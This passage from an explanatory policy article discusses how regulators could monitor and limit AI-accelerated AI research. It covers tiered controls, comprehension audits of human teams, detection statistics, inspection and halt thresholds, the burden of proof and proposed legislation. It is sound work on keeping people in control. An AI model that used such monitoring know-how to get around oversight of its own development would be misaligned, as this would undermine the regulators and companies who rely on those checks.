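| 2 | Optimises towards a goal that people have fixed | Isolated systems and stored logs |
| 3 | Proposes its own hypotheses and changes a model's structure | Limited resources and compulsory outside tests |
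| 4 | Carries out most of the research process | Special licence and continuous audit |
| 5 | Completes the whole cycle of self-improvement | No unsupervised development; international evaluation of all experiments |

The proposal would also bar a system from evaluating changes it suggested, and would require people to approve every major change. An inspector could check much of this from a company's logs and its lists of what AI may do without permission, and would not have to estimate how the company would do without AI.

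But the fourth tier begins where AI does "most" of the research, which again raises the problem of measuring AI's share. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that in August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work and at least collaborated on more than 90%. "Leading" meant completing most of a task while a person supervised. Anthropic would be in the fourth tier if collaboration counted, but probably not otherwise. The tiers are also a poor measure of speed, since AI could greatly accelerate a company's research while people still approved every change.

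### Testing whether people understand the work

A person can also easily satisfy an approval requirement by approving changes without reading them. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without understanding is meaningless. They propose *comprehension audits*, in which outside experts choose a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student.

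The team gets short notice, and the meeting might last up to 90 minutes. Team members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. For each important part of the design, the software and the process, at least one member has to give a thorough explanation, and the team must be familiar with the results. They do not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can. If the team fails, the company must pause every release that depends on that work until the team can show they understand it. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's permission to release anything.

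Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many randomly chosen audits an agency would need. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. A single failure is weak evidence, however, because 17 audits would find at least one 58% of the time even at a company with a 5% failure rate. Acting only after three failures in 17 audits would work better, since it would wrongly flag the company with the 5% rate 5% of the time and catch the one with the 25% rate 84% of the time.

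The agency can calculate these error rates in advance and reduce them by doing more audits, which is an advantage over an estimate of acceleration. But the calculation assumes that auditors grade consistently, and nobody has tried the method at a frontier company. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading rules are immature. They also note that few organisations have the expertise for such audits, and that those organisations mostly depend on AI companies' cooperation.

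A study of open-source AI projects offers some evidence that human attention is falling behind code output. Regular contributors' median code output rose by 183% between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level on changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% on the rest. Roughly the same drop would result if reviewers wrote as many comments as before about nearly three times as much code. The figures do not measure how well anyone understood the code, and private laboratories may differ.

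A comprehension audit would not replace a limit on speed. A company whose staff understood everything could pass the audit while progressing four times as fast as before, and a company that was barely progressing could fail it. The audits suit a law meant to keep people in control of the research, but a law meant to give society time to adapt would still need some measure of pace.

### The cost of waiting for a better estimate

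None of these difficulties justifies waiting for precise estimates. A researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed warned that a red line set too early could hold back useful work, but that one set too late is useless when people need it. Rep. Pat Harrigan, who co-leads the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, wants the government to understand AI's part in building AI "before the technology outruns our ability to measure it", according to Rep. Whitesides's office.

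Suppose a company's pace jumps from 1.5 times its old rate to 2.5 times. An agency that averages the past 12 months will not get a figure of 2 until six months after the jump. If its review then takes eleven weeks, as METR's did, it will reach a decision about eight and a half months after the jump. In that time, the company will have made progress that would have taken about 21 months at its old rate. A shorter averaging period would reveal the change sooner but would include fewer models, so the estimate would be less certain.

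The evidence on Anthropic did give some warning. In August, SiliconANGLE reported, the company wrote that its pace had not yet doubled but that it was less confident of this than before. In late September, according to Mowshowitz, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. Either statement would have been a good reason to look more closely, though not enough to support a ban.

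### Rules that allow for error

How certain an agency needs to be depends on what it does next. Let *p* be the chance that a company is above the limit, *F* the cost of acting when it is not, and *M* the cost of failing to act when it is. If acting prevents the harm, the agency should act when *p*·*M* is greater than (1 − *p*)·*F*, which means when

p > F/(F + M)

An estimate that is too weak to justify a halt can still be good enough to justify an inspection. Suppose, for illustration, that failing to act does 20 units of harm, a needless inspection does 1 and a needless halt does 40. The agency should then inspect when the chance is above 5% and order a halt when it is above 67%. At 37%, or even 56%, it should inspect but not order a halt.

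A law could put this into practice with two cutoffs. Using the benchmark interval, an estimate above about 1.5 would lead to an inspection, and if legislators required 95% confidence for a halt, the estimate would have to exceed 2.6. Using the wider range, the cutoffs would be about 1.2 and 3.4. Inspectors would then visit almost any company that had sped up noticeably, which may be acceptable when only a handful of companies are at the frontier.

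When an estimate falls between the two numbers, the burden of proof decides the outcome. With an estimate of 1.9, an agency could not prove that the company was above 2, nor could the company prove that it was below. If the agency has to prove its case, a company benefits from keeping poor records and redacting what it has, because a wider interval makes proof harder. If the company has to prove that it is below the limit, it has a reason to collect better data and show them to the agency. Companies also hold nearly all the relevant evidence, which is another reason to put the burden on them. But a company might then try many analyses and submit the most favourable one, so the agency would have to specify the method beforehand.

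Chan and colleagues argue that no single metric tracks automation perfectly, but that combining several can reduce errors because some make up for the weaknesses of others. They suggest that governments collect the most sensitive metrics confidentially, including how companies divide their compute. A growing share of compute used to run AI inside the company would be a sign of automation that is fairly easy to measure.

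Suppose three indicators each detect a dangerous acceleration 80% of the time and give a false alarm 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, acting only when at least two signal danger raises detection to about 90% and cuts false alarms to about 10%. If all three are wrong in the same cases, combining them gains nothing. Code counts, staff surveys and estimates of AI's share of the acceleration could easily be wrong together, because agents that produce a lot of code also impress the people whose judgement supplies the other two measures. Compute records and comprehension audits would add evidence that is more independent.

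*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a simpler trigger. An assessor would measure AI progress, establish its usual trend, and check whether a new model breaks it. This test would probably have flagged Mythos Preview in April. It would not have shown whether AI's help or the model's size caused the break, but an inspector could investigate that. A ban triggered this way would penalise a company for any unusually good model.

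The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) also puts monitoring before limits. It would let federal evaluators request metrics that a developer keeps "in the ordinary course of business". Such metrics are harder to distort than figures prepared for a regulator because the company relies on them too, although it could stop keeping an awkward one. Developers would have to disclose metrics only under agreements that let the government test models before release, so a developer that signed no such agreement would not have to disclose anything under the bill.
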